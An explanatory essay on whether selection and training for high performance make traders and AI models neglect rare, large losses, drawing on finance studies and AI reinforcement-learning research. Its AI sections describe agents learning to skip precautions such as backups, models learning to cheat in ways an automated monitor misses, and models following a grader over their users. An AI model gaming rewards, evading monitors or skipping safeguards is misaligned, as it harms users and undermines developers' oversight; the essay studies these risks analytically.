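# Do gains in capability bring systematic blind spots about risk?

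## What counts as a blind spot about risk

A blind spot about risk is a consistent failure to give a risk enough weight, in belief or in action. Critics have long alleged that successful traders, bankers and fund managers have one, and that the habits that made them money also exposed them to rare losses that wiped out their gains. A similar question now arises for AI systems, which developers train and select for high scores and which keep improving on most measures. It is unclear whether that process also makes the systems neglect rare, large losses.

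Finance is the usual comparison because firms there measure results closely and act on them. Coates and Page (2009), in *A Note on Trader Sharpe Ratios*, studied 53 traders on one London trading floor, where losing traders did not last long and the most successful could earn over $10 million a year. But the losses that matter most are so rare that most track records do not contain one. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, calculated how many years of data an investor would need to estimate the chance of a disaster from past frequency alone, to within two percentage points either way, if the true chance were 5% a year. The standard error of a frequency p observed over T years is √(p(1 − p)/T), and setting it to 0.01 with p = 0.05 gives T = 475 years. At the same 5% annual risk, a manager with a ten-year record has a 60% chance of never having met the disaster.

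The comparison is loose because the finance evidence comes from separate studies of different groups (short-term traders, chief financial officers and hedge fund managers), and few of those studies look at top performers separately.

### Capability and the pressure that raises it

Capability here means how well a system does on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and task completion. One convenient measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and gives more credit for doing well on the harder ones. The scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. When the index launched, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that a model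 could complete with a 50% success rate. If that rule holds across the 20-point gap, GPT-5 could handle tasks about sixteen times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet could.

Epoch AI admits that developers can tune a model to the index's benchmarks, and that a specialised model may score low while excelling in its own field. The index's main advantage for this question is that it is not designed to test risk judgement. If good risk judgement were part of the definition of capability, there would be little point in asking whether capable models judge risk badly. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) use the index to rank the models whose forecasts they test. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) had language models trade in a simulated market, and they also based their measure of capability on general tests that involve no trading.

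Optimisation pressure is any process that keeps or strengthens what scored well, such as hiring and firing on results or choosing among versions of a model. Lo's arithmetic shows how strong the effect of choosing alone can be. Suppose funds have no skill, and each has a performance score drawn at random around zero with a standard deviation of one. The best of five funds will score 1.16 on average, and the best of thirty will score 2.04. The second score is higher only because there are more funds to choose from.

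Reinforcement learning applies the same kind of pressure during a model's training. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In GRPO, a mainstream version, the model makes perhaps sixteen attempts at one task, and each becomes more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. The training normally aims to maximize the average reward over sampled attempts, written J = E[r]. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two models with the same average can differ greatly in how often they produce an exceptional result. They focus on rare successes, but models with the same average can also differ in how often they produce rare disasters.

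In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) worry about disasters involving agents, which are AI systems that act through software tools. They compare a precaution to an insurance premium because checking before acting gives up a little every time to prevent a rare harm. Suppose acting at once earns 10 points nine times in ten and loses 5 points the tenth time, for an average of 8.5, while checking first always earns 8. Training on the average would then favour acting at once.

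If a 5-point loss accurately reflects the harm of an accident, not checking is the better choice over many repetitions, because it averages 8.5 points and checking averages 8. It becomes a mistake when the penalty understates the harm, or when the sample contains no accidents to learn from. If one attempt in a thousand causes an accident, a group of sixteen attempts has less than a 2% chance of including one. One family of reinforcement learning methods, which *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes, instead maximises the average of only the worst outcomes. In the example, checking averages 8 over the worst tenth of attempts, compared with −5 for not checking.

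### Tail risk and the Sharpe ratio

Tail risk is the chance of an outcome that is rare and very bad. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) described tail risks as those that do severe harm with small probability and pay generously the rest of the time. The generous pay is why people take these risks. For example, a trader who sells insurance against a market crash might make $1 million in nineteen years out of twenty and lose $15 million in the twentieth. The average profit is small, at 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 15 = $0.2 million a year, and the trader earns it over the long run only if he can survive the bad year.

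Investors usually judge such a record by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. A fund that earns 10% when government bills pay 4%, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a ratio of 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation makes sense because, as Coates and Page explain, a $10 million gain is little evidence of skill if the trader could just as easily have lost $100 million.

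The standard deviation is usually estimated from the record, which is a problem if the record contains no bad year. Suppose the crash insurer's profit in calm years has a standard deviation of $0.5 million. (If the trade ties up no capital, the Sharpe ratio is average profit divided by its standard deviation.) Over a run of calm years the ratio is about 2, which is excellent. Including the bad year at its proper frequency raises the standard deviation to about $3.5 million and lowers the ratio to 0.06.

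### One trade, three explanations

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is well below the current market price, the option is "out of the money" and pays only if the market falls a long way. Selling such options amounts to selling crash insurance. Lo simulated this strategy with actual prices from 1992 to 1999 for an imaginary fund he named Capital Decimation Partners. Each month the fund sold puts on the S&P 500, the main index of large US shares, with the fixed price set about 7% below the market. This took no insight into markets, but the fund lost money in 6 of the 96 months, against 36 for the index, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94, against 0.98. It lost 18.3% in August 1998 and 16.2% in September, but still finished that year up 87.3%.

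Three hypothetical traders sell the same number of the same puts on the terms above. Each makes $1 million in a calm year and has a 5% chance each year of losing $15 million.

Suppose a trader who has never lived through a crash puts the chance of one at half a percent and does not know the risk she is running. Missing data could explain her mistake, but Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford (2021), in *Outlier Blindness*, propose that people also register an outcome they seldom encounter as less extreme than it was. In their experiment, participants were poor at telling two values apart when one lay outside the range they had grown used to. If this account is right, a trader could witness a crash and still underrate the next one.

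Her colleague has written "5%" in his own risk report but sized the position as if the figure were zero, so he has the knowledge and does not use it. Merrill and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 price data from the Brazilian hyperinflation of 1985–1989 and asked for a forecast. The model wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but followed the trend anyway, and its middle forecast was about seven million times the eventual outcome. The possible reversal it mentioned had almost no effect on the forecast, though it is debatable whether a sentence in a model's output counts as knowledge.

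The remaining trader works for a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. She also believes the chance of a loss is 5%, and she keeps $15 million in reserve for the year it happens. Lo points out that catastrophe reinsurers deal in this kind of tail risk "with full knowledge of the loss profile and probabilities". Her willingness to accept a risk she has judged correctly is risk appetite, which is not in itself a blind spot.

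There is a 60% chance that all three will report ten good years in a row. Anyone who saw only their trades and profits could not tell them apart. Something like this happened on a large scale before 2008, when investors barely reacted to news that the US housing bubble had burst. Some economists blame greed, and others blame beliefs that people had a motive to hold. Payzan-LeNestour and Woodford add misperception as a possible explanation. The positions investors held are compatible with any of these explanations.

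A trader who knows the odds but will not bear the loss is harder to classify. Coates and Page describe one who makes his bank $100 million a year for four years, collects a $20 million bonus each time, and loses $500 million in the fifth. Over the five years, the bank loses $100 million and the trader gains $80 million. He judged his own risk correctly, but his pay scheme gave him no reason to count the bank's loss. An AI agent could be in a similar position if its reward omits a loss that falls on the user. Dong and colleagues argue that the user's preferences, rather than the average reward, should determine whether a precaution is worth taking. More generally, "due weight" seems best read as the weight that whoever bears the loss would give the risk if they understood it.

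### How to score a belief about risk

Researchers cannot tell what someone believes from a bet, so they ask forecasters for their beliefs and check them against events. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated lender gives each of 50 borrowers a 20% chance of default, about ten of them should default. Overconfidence here means giving probabilities that are too extreme or forecast ranges that are too narrow. It differs from optimism, which is an error about the average outcome.

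The common measure for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a crash a 5% chance scores 0.0025 if there is no crash and 0.9025 if there is one. When the true chance is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is smallest at p = q, so forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

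But the score penalizes errors in the tail very little. If the true chance of a crash is 5%, a forecaster who says 1% has underrated it by a factor of five, but the error adds an average of only 0.04², or 0.0016, to the score. Saying 54% when the true chance is 50% adds the same amount. In every year without a crash, the forecaster who said 1% also gets a better score than one who said 5%, 0.0001 against 0.0025. The formula does not include the size of the loss, which is one reason Merrill and colleagues also score forecasts across the whole range of outcomes, including extremes.

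For quantities such as next year's stock market return, the equivalent check is interval coverage. The forecaster names a low figure and a high figure, giving the result a 1-in-10 chance of falling below the first and a 1-in-10 chance of landing above the second. Over many forecasts, the range between them should contain the outcome 80% of the time. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked financial executives, mostly chief financial officers, for such ranges, and only 36% of the ranges contained the outcome.

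Coverage can also miss blind spots about risk. A forecaster whose 80% ranges catch 80 outcomes in 100, with all 20 misses on the low side, has perfect coverage but seriously underestimates losses. Even a perfect 80% range may leave out a crash with a 5% chance, because the range excludes the worst tenth of outcomes by design. Neither measure assesses position sizing, the decision of how much to stake on a view, so the trader who wrote "5%" and then ignored it would score exactly as well as the reinsurer.

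### Where the disagreement lies

There are five competing views of how optimisation pressure affects the handling of risk. Selection on past results may favour those who carry a hidden risk that has not yet caused losses. Success, or the training that produces it, may breed overconfidence. Rewards may leave out rare losses, so that ignoring them is rewarded, as Rajan feared of fund managers whose income depended on beating their peers. Coates and Page suggest instead that skill improves the handling of risk, since the experienced traders they studied earned more per unit of risk than beginners did. Ross and colleagues focus on many capable models making the same mistake at once, rather than on the individual. These views divide over two questions of fact. One is whether more capable models are worse at forecasting reversals, such as a boom that turns into a crash. The other is whether a model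 that neglects a risk has failed to detect it, or has detected it and proceeded anyway.

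## The view that selection on past results favours hidden risk

Firms promote people who earn more than their colleagues. If some of those people earned more by taking a risk that has not yet gone wrong, promotion will favour them, even if nobody is biased or greedy. A trader may honestly believe in her method, and her manager may reward her for what looks like good work. The argument requires only that methods differ and that firms keep the highest earners.

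Suppose 500 managers follow a careful strategy that earns 1 per period. Another 500 follow a risky strategy that has a 99% chance of earning 1.2 each period and a 1% chance of losing 100. The risky strategy earns an average of 0.99 × 1.2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.188 per period. But the chance of getting through 50 periods without a loss is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. After 50 periods, about 300 risky managers have earned 60 each, the careful managers have earned 50 each, and the other 200 or so risky managers have lost money overall. If a firm ranks all 1,000 by profit, risky managers will fill roughly the first 300 places. If it promotes those 300, it can expect them to earn 0.188 each in the next period, compared with 1 each for careful managers.

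Longer records only partly solve the problem. After 500 periods, only about three of the risky managers would still have a clean record, but they would hold the top three places. This survivorship bias can distort any study of successful traders, so Coates and Page checked for it in theirs.

Which type of manager survives depends largely on the firm's rule for firing people. Suppose a firm has 100 managers, half of them careful and half risky, and recruits equally from both types. If it fires only those who lose money, the risky type slowly disappears, with its share halving in about 140 periods. If it instead replaces the worst-performing tenth every period, the careful type disappears quickly, and after about ten periods the only careful managers left are the newest recruits. In a typical period at most one risky manager has a disaster, so nine or ten of the ten managers replaced are careful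 ones who earned 1 while the risky managers who avoided disaster earned 1.2.

The example's weakness is that disasters strike managers independently, so a firm that grouped its managers by strategy would see plenty of disasters in the risky group and could work out the odds. If all the risky managers had instead sold insurance against the same crash, there would be a 60% chance that none of them had lost anything in 50 periods, in which case the firm would have no failures to learn from.

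### When luck lasts

Selection can also go wrong when everyone's strategy is equally risky. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens simulated 50 firms in *When More Selection Is Worse* (2017). A firm's performance is its skill, which is either 1 (high) or 0 (low), plus a random number for luck, which the firm draws when it enters and keeps for life. Every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%, and each new firm has a 50% chance of high skill. The researchers ran the simulation 10,000 times, for 100 periods each time.

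The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck came from a normal distribution. With a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are much more common, the share rose at first and then fell back to nearly 50%. In that case, a firm that had survived 100 periods was less likely to be skilled than one that had survived 20.

This happens because each round of removals raises the performance a firm needs to survive, so only firms with extreme performance last for long. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a new firm with performance p is skilled. If luck is normally distributed (mean 0, variance 1), the odds are e^(p − ½) to 1, which grow without limit as p rises. With the long-tailed distribution used in the simulation, a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, the odds are (1 + p²)/(1 + (p − 1)²) to 1. These peak at about 2.6 to 1, when p is about 1.6, then fall back towards even as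 p rises further.

| Performance of a new firm | Chance it is skilled, normal luck | Chance it is skilled, long-tailed luck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 5 | 99% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50.5% |

If firms draw new luck every period, the share of skilled firms keeps rising with either distribution, because each period is a separate test and a firm with low skill is unlikely to pass many. Denrell and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which a firm's performance starts as before and then changes by a new random amount each period. They found that with long-tailed luck, the share of skilled firms still falls eventually if enough firms leave each period.

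In this model, skill is unrelated to risk-taking because every firm draws its luck from the same distribution. So it shows that extreme results can mislead, not that winners hide risk. In the main version, a lucky firm stays lucky forever, so an investor who picked it would never regret it, but someone who copied its methods in the hope of doing as well would lose out.

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a related model in 2012, about individual top performers. As *A normative theory of luck* summarises it, exceptional success tends to come from settings where early success makes later success more likely, and in such settings early luck can outweigh merit. In a simple numerical version, half of all players have a 60% chance of winning a round and half have a 40% chance. Some play ten independent rounds, while for an equal number of others the first result repeats in all ten. Of the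 players who win nine rounds, 96% are the more skilled type. Only 60% of those who win all ten are, because nearly all of them won the first round and had that result repeated, so someone looking for skill should choose from the players with nine wins.

The 2012 model does not involve hidden risk either, but a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March comes closer. In March's model, according to *A normative theory of luck*, winning against intense competition requires excessive risk-taking rather than merit. In the earlier example, the best of thirty funds without skill scored 2.04 on average. If all thirty doubled their standard deviation and lost half a point of average performance by doing so, the best would score about 3.6. Unlike the risk of a rare disaster, though, wide swings in both directions are easy to see in a track record.

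### Copying a skilled manager's record

Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, showed that a manager with no skill can copy a skilled manager's returns by selling insurance against rare events. In their example, a man named Oz raises $100 million and promises to beat government bonds by 10% a year. He sells contracts at a fair price of $100,000 each, and each pays the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens by the end of the year. He puts all the money in Treasury bills that yield 4%, which lets him cover about 111 contracts.

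There is a 90% chance that the event does not happen and the fund grows to about $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and leaves his investors with about $4.5 million in interest. There is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that the fund runs for five years and closes without a crash, and that nobody ever finds out about the risk.

The same method can imitate any record. To beat a benchmark by a factor of x in one year, the manager sells enough contracts to multiply the fund by x with probability 1/x and lose everything otherwise. Since x × 1/x = 1, the fund does no better on average than the benchmark. Over several years, the chance of copying the whole record is 1 divided by the product of the yearly factors. A manager with no skill therefore has a 61% chance (1/1.05¹⁰) of imitating someone who beats the market by 5% every year for ten years.

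If the copy survives, its returns match the original's exactly, so every statistic an investor could calculate from them, including the Sharpe ratio, is the same for both managers. The fund's survival is the investor's only evidence of skill, and it is weak. Suppose one manager in ten can beat the market by 5% a year and the other nine are copying. After ten good years, the chance that a surviving manager is skilled has risen from 10% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.61), or about 15%, where 0.61 is the chance that a copier survives.

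The manager's intentions make no difference to this result. Foster and Young point out that a con artist who knows he has no skill does the same damage as an unskilled manager who believes he has some. The usual fees make the strategy profitable for both. Investors could learn more from what a fund owns and owes than from its returns. Foster and Young agree that inspecting a fund's holdings and debts would help, but they warn that it is extremely hard to design a measure of risk that managers cannot get around with derivatives.

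It is less clear how many managers do this. Foster and Young doubt that anyone uses a scheme as transparent as Oz's, but they think more sophisticated versions probably exist. They cite a 2004 study by Agarwal and Naik, which found that many equity-oriented hedge funds have payoffs resembling those of a fund that sells crash insurance on the S&P 500. This is the best evidence here that the risk is common in real funds, but it does not show that managers took it knowingly or that the top-ranked funds carry more of it than the rest.

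### Selection in AI training

An AI agent can improve its test scores by skipping precautions, such as backing up a database before changing it, much as a trader can improve returns by selling options. Developers could select for this habit when they reward sampled attempts, choose among training runs, or pick the best of many answers.

The effect of rewards is the easiest to write down. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrowed an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to describe how a trait spreads during reinforcement learning even though the reward does not target it. For a trait that one can read off from the output, the change in its average level after a training step is

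ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the output's new probability divided by its old one. Say that half of an agent's attempts skip the backup, and that a training step makes each of those attempts 10% more likely and the others 10% less likely. The covariance is then 0.05, and the share of attempts that skip the backup rises from 50% to 55%.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model trained to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The prompts contained a hint from another person, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time depending on the training run, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The researchers then measured how easily wrong hints swayed the model, and the equation closely matched the changes. Because the equation is true by algebra, this result mainly confirms that one can estimate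 its terms from samples. It does not show which traits go along with high reward in practice. In a simpler simulation, they also found that a trait cannot spread if no output displays it at the start.

Details of the training method can affect whether skipping precautions goes along with high reward. The original form of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of sixteen attempts with the payoffs from the managers' example, eight might check first and earn 1 while the other eight skip the check. About 92% of such groups have no accident, and in those groups each skipping attempt scores +1 and each checking attempt scores −1.

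If a group has one accident, the attempt that caused it gets about −3.9, and the other fifteen each get about +0.25, including the seven that also skipped the check. Because of the division, the accident would still get about −3.9 if it lost a million points instead of 100. In total, the skipping attempts gain 8 points in a group without an accident and lose about 2 in a group with one. So training pushes the model towards skipping the check, even though the reward includes the full penalty for every accident and checking earns five times as much on average. Without the division, GRPO would push the model towards checking, given enough accidents to learn from.

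Choosing among finished training runs resembles choosing among traders, because rare failures may not show up in past results. If a model causes an accident once in 1,000 tasks, it has a 61% chance of completing a 500-task test without one. Runs can also differ a lot from the same starting point. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained one small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and the resulting models described themselves very differently. That was a toy project in which the model chose its own reward, so ordinary runs may vary much less. The largest runs also occupy over ten thousand chips for weeks (Lambert, 2026, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*), so no developer can train hundreds of them to choose from. Selection among full runs is therefore probably weaker than selection among traders.

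Choosing among answers takes far fewer resources, and the selection pressure can be much stronger. In best-of-many sampling, a model produces several answers to the same question and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to use as training data. Suppose only 5% of a model's answers take the risky shortcut, with the same payoffs as before. If the program picks the best of sixteen, about 56% of its picks will take the shortcut. Lasting luck can also cause trouble here, because a program that overrates an answer will overrate it every time it scores it. If such errors have a long tail, the top-scoring answers in very large samples will mostly be those with the biggest errors. Trying a model on new tasks is more like drawing new luck each period, which favours skill.

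Penalising every risky shortcut that developers notice may not solve the problem. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warn that when training penalises cheating flagged by an automated monitor, the model can learn to cheat in ways that the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then removing those parameters after training. In tests on small models, this also prevented cheating that the monitors could not detect. Cheating is not the same as taking a hidden risk, but penalising only the risks that developers notice could similarly teach a model to take risks that they miss.

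### Which habits spread

Researchers have begun to ask more generally which habits training selects for. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

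An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gives the reasoning. A general habit gets practice in every environment, while a trick that works in only one gets practice only there. As developers add environments, the general habit can overtake the tricks even if it starts out rare. The model assumes that practising the tricks does not improve the general habit, or vice versa, which the post calls "probably pretty unrealistic". One reader also objected that the model leaves out the effort needed to learn a skill.

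For rare losses, this prediction could go either way. Checking for disasters and ignoring them are both general habits, and which one spreads should depend on how many environments contain a disaster that lowers the model's reward. The evidence on reward-seeking itself is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions followed the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

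These experiments measured how models respond to hints, how they describe themselves and whom they try to please, not rare, large losses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested models from over 100 training pipelines in over 250 environments unlike those in training. Their method might suit this question, but they were studying unintended goals. There is no direct evidence that selection has given any AI system a hidden tail risk. The case rests on arithmetic, an analogy with fund managers, and experiments with other traits.

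### Can training supply the missing disasters?

The best reply to the argument is that AI developers, unlike traders, can simulate disasters. A trader may see one or two crashes in a career, which is far shorter than the 475 years of data in Lo's calculation. A model can make 475 attempts at a task almost at once. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning at the frontier now covers about a million environments, and that a single model, Beam, made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. If one attempt in a million caused an accident, that run would contain about 100 accidents. Developers can also stage accidents more often than they would naturally occur.

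This reply is strong for accidents that developers can foresee and penalise in the reward. Selection favours hidden risk because disasters are missing from the record, and here the record would contain many of them. But 100 million attempts at tasks in which nothing can go badly wrong would include no disasters, so the number of environments with realistic disasters matters more than the number of attempts.

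A model might also learn to recognise the staged disasters rather than the danger. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, a model could learn to make backups only when a task looks like the training exercises about backups, and it would still have a perfect record in training.

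Developers also have to decide how often to stage an accident. With the payoffs in the managers' example, skipping the check is the better choice if the chance of an accident is below about 1 in 500. If they stage an accident in one attempt in ten, the model will learn to check every time, even in work where the real chance is 1 in 10,000 and checking wastes effort. Developers can correct for this by giving the staged accidents less weight, but to choose the weight they need to know how often accidents really happen. They may be able to measure that for a software failure, but for a financial crash they would have to estimate it from the same short history that traders have.

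## The view that success makes finance professionals overconfident

One view is that a trader who keeps winning may come to overestimate her skill, and then forecast too confidently and bet too much. This differs from selection, which can leave a firm with a lot of hidden risk without changing anyone's beliefs.

Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean gave this idea its best-known form in a 2001 model. Traders in the model do not know their own ability and have to infer it from their results. They credit their successes to skill too readily, which psychologists call self-attribution bias.

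In a simple version, half of all traders are skilled and win 60% of their rounds, and the other half are unskilled and win 40%. A trader who follows Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that she is skilled by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, after each win and divides them by 1.5 after each loss. A biased trader multiplies the odds by an extra factor γ after each win but updates correctly after a loss. If γ is also 1.5, she in effect counts every win twice.

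| Record | Correct belief that she is skilled | Biased belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 win | 60% | 69% |
| 1 loss | 40% | 40% |
| 7 wins, 3 losses | 84% | 99% |
| 5 wins, 5 losses | 50% | 88% |
| 4 wins, 6 losses | 31% | 69% |

After five wins and five losses, the biased trader gives herself a 58% chance of winning the next round, although her record supports only 50%. To maximise long-run growth on an even-money bet, a trader should stake a share 2p − 1 of her capital, where p is her chance of winning. The biased trader's overestimate would therefore lead her to stake 15% of her capital when she should stake nothing.

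An unskilled trader who counts each win twice would never learn that she is unskilled, because in ten typical rounds she wins four and loses six but counts the four wins as eight. If she counted each win as less than one and a half, she would eventually learn. Gervais and Odean expect experience to correct people in the end, according to *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2005), so their model predicts the most overconfidence among people who have done well but have not been in the job for long.

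The unbiased trader in the table also rightly becomes more confident as she wins. Evidence of overconfidence therefore has to show that winners gain more confidence than their record supports.

### After a run of good forecasts

The closest test of this view involves stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings every quarter. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?*, Hilary and Menzly (2006) studied analysts who had been more accurate than the median over the previous four quarters. These analysts' next forecasts tended to be less accurate and further from the consensus. Hilary and Menzly attribute this to the analysts overrating their own ability after a short run of success.

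Gilles Hilary and Charles Hsu later found a similar pattern among managers who forecast their own firms' earnings, according to *overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (2012), an article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. After a series of accurate forecasts, managers were more likely to issue a less accurate one. Hilary and Hsu think these managers relied too much on private information and too little on public signals.

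Regression to the mean would cause some decline after a good run even without overconfidence. If all analysts were equally skilled, one in sixteen would beat the median four times in a row by luck, and that group would be only average the next time. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the movement away from the consensus. The consensus is an average of many forecasts and is usually more accurate than a single one, so analysts with an accurate run will often have been close to it, and their next forecast will probably be further away.

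But regression to the mean can only bring a group back to average, so if formerly accurate analysts become worse than their colleagues, luck cannot be the whole explanation. Hilary and Menzly report that their result is large enough to matter economically and holds up under different estimation methods and controls, which also makes luck less likely. Job security is harder to rule out as an explanation. Analysts with good records may feel safe enough in their jobs to make bold forecasts, even if they don't overrate themselves.

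### Ranges after a hit and after a miss

Deaves, Lüders and Schröder tested the same idea with forecast ranges from a monthly survey of about 350 financial practitioners in Germany. From February 2003, respondents gave a 90% range for the DAX, the main German share index, six months ahead. Two years of data contain very few separate six-month periods, so the researchers converted each range into a one-month range. They assumed steady growth in the index and divided the distance from the central forecast to each end of the range by √6. In the best months about 80% of these one-month ranges contained the outcome, and in many months fewer than half did.

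Deaves and colleagues then compared each person's range with their range a month later. Ranges narrowed by about 4% of the average width after a hit and widened by about 5% after a miss. They concluded that success increases overconfidence.

Narrowing a range after a hit could be sensible learning. The paper's answer is that these people should not have narrowed their ranges at all, since their earlier ranges had missed far more than 10% of the time, and so did their later ones. This is a good answer, but other parts of the data fit poorly with the view that success breeds overconfidence. Self-attribution bias should make people react more to a hit than to a miss, but the two reactions were about equal. An accurate central forecast, which is closer to what most people mean by success, had no significant effect on the width of the next range. Hits and misses also explained less than 1% of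 the variation in how ranges changed.

Averaged over 24 months, people whose range had just contained the outcome were right 62% of the time in the following month, compared with 46% for people who had just missed. So the recently successful were overconfident, but less so than the rest, probably because people who habitually give wide ranges hit more often. This comparison does not rule out that a hit makes a given person slightly less likely to be right the next month. *The dynamics of overconfidence* (2010), the journal version, draws a milder conclusion and describes the equal reactions to success and failure as a degree of rational learning.

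In *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues followed American finance executives in the same way. They had 4,643 cases in which an executive gave an 80% range for the coming year's return on the S&P 500, saw the result, and then gave a new range. After adjusting for differences between people and between quarters, they found that executives whose range had missed the result widened their next one by about 2 percentage points, from an average of 12.3. A range based on the history of the index would be 40.6 points wide.

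Regression to the mean is a problem here too, because wide ranges are more likely to hit. Across all forecasts, ranges averaged 14.3 points wide, with those that hit averaging 20.7 and those that missed 11.7. In an earlier part of the same survey, Ben-David and colleagues found a correlation of 0.53 between an executive's successive widths, relative to other respondents. If executives learned nothing and their widths drifted back towards the average at that rate, they would narrow by about 3.0 points after a hit and widen by about 1.2 after a miss. Before any adjustments, they actually narrowed by 2.7 and widened by 1.6. This rough estimate suggests that much of what looks like a response to success or failure could be drift.

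If the response to misses is real, it is still too weak. Boutros and colleagues estimate that an executive widens the range by 3 points after a first miss and not at all by the ninth. If the effect fades steadily in between, nine misses add about 13.5 points in total, for a range of roughly 26 points. The executives who started with the narrowest ranges learned the least, widening them by 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those who were best calibrated at the start. Boutros and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model in which people who think the market varies little also hold that belief firmly. In this account, overconfidence persists because people learn slowly from failure, whether or not they have succeeded before.

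In *Learning to be overprecise*, Merkle and Schreiber (2024) repeated both studies with more than 40,000 ranges from 20 years of the German survey. Forecasters again narrowed their ranges after hits and widened them after misses, but not by enough to become well calibrated. As a group, they were overconfident throughout the 20 years and showed no sign of learning.

### Are better forecasters more overconfident?

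Two other studies of German forecasters compare people by how well they perform, with different results. Gloede and Menkhoff (2014), in *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence*, asked 105 professionals who forecast exchange rates to rank themselves among their peers, then compared the answers with their true ranks. Forecasters with more recent success were more overconfident, as Gervais and Odean would predict. But overconfidence was moderate on average, and many forecasters underrated themselves. Overrating one's rank is also a different error from giving too narrow a range, because someone can overrate her rank and still give a range that reflects how uncertain the market is.

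Deaves, Lei and Schröder (2019), in *Forecaster Overconfidence and Market Survey Performance*, found that overconfidence was more typical of weak forecasters. They made more extreme forecasts, and their forecast ranges contained the outcome less often. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best performers are the most overconfident, although a weak forecaster could still become more overconfident after a lucky run.

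The evidence on experience is also mixed. In the 2005 study, three more years in financial markets were associated with a hit rate about 1.2 percentage points lower. If long careers are a sign of success, this supports the success view. But if past success had made the experienced forecasters more confident, they would have given narrower ranges, and their ranges were not significantly narrower. Their central forecasts were less accurate. The researchers suggest this may be because people make less effort as they get older. Gloede and Menkhoff found tentative evidence that more experienced professionals were less overconfident, and that fund managers were too, perhaps because they get immediate feedback.

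Success may matter more when a whole market shares it. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder found that forecasters' average range narrowed after a month in which the DAX rose, though they had only about two years of monthly data. Markets are often calmer when prices are rising, so some of the narrowing may have been reasonable. If the pattern is real, forecasters would give their narrowest ranges at the end of a long boom, when a reversal would do the most damage.

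### Finance executives and everyone else

The most striking evidence of overconfidence in finance does not compare successful people with unsuccessful ones. Ben-David and colleagues studied 13,346 forecasts of the S&P 500 that finance executives made between 2001 and 2011. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% did. On average, they put the low end of the range, which the return should fall below one time in ten, at −2.7%. The equivalent figure in the historical record since 1950 was −13.4%.

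The return fell below the low end 30% of the time, three times as often as it should have. It also rose above the high end 33% of the time, so the executives underestimated gains about as often as losses. The errors were more one-sided in quarters when option prices implied that investors expected large swings, with the return falling below the low end 41% of the time.

This overconfidence may affect what firms do. Executives with narrower ranges tended to work at firms that invested and borrowed more, although Ben-David and colleagues could not show that one caused the other. It is still hard to attribute the overconfidence to success. Boards do not choose chief financial officers for their ability to predict the stock market, and these executives' forecasts had no detectable predictive power. If firm size is a rough sign of a successful career, the more successful executives were slightly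 less overconfident, since 38% of the ranges from executives at larger firms contained the actual result, against 34% at smaller firms.

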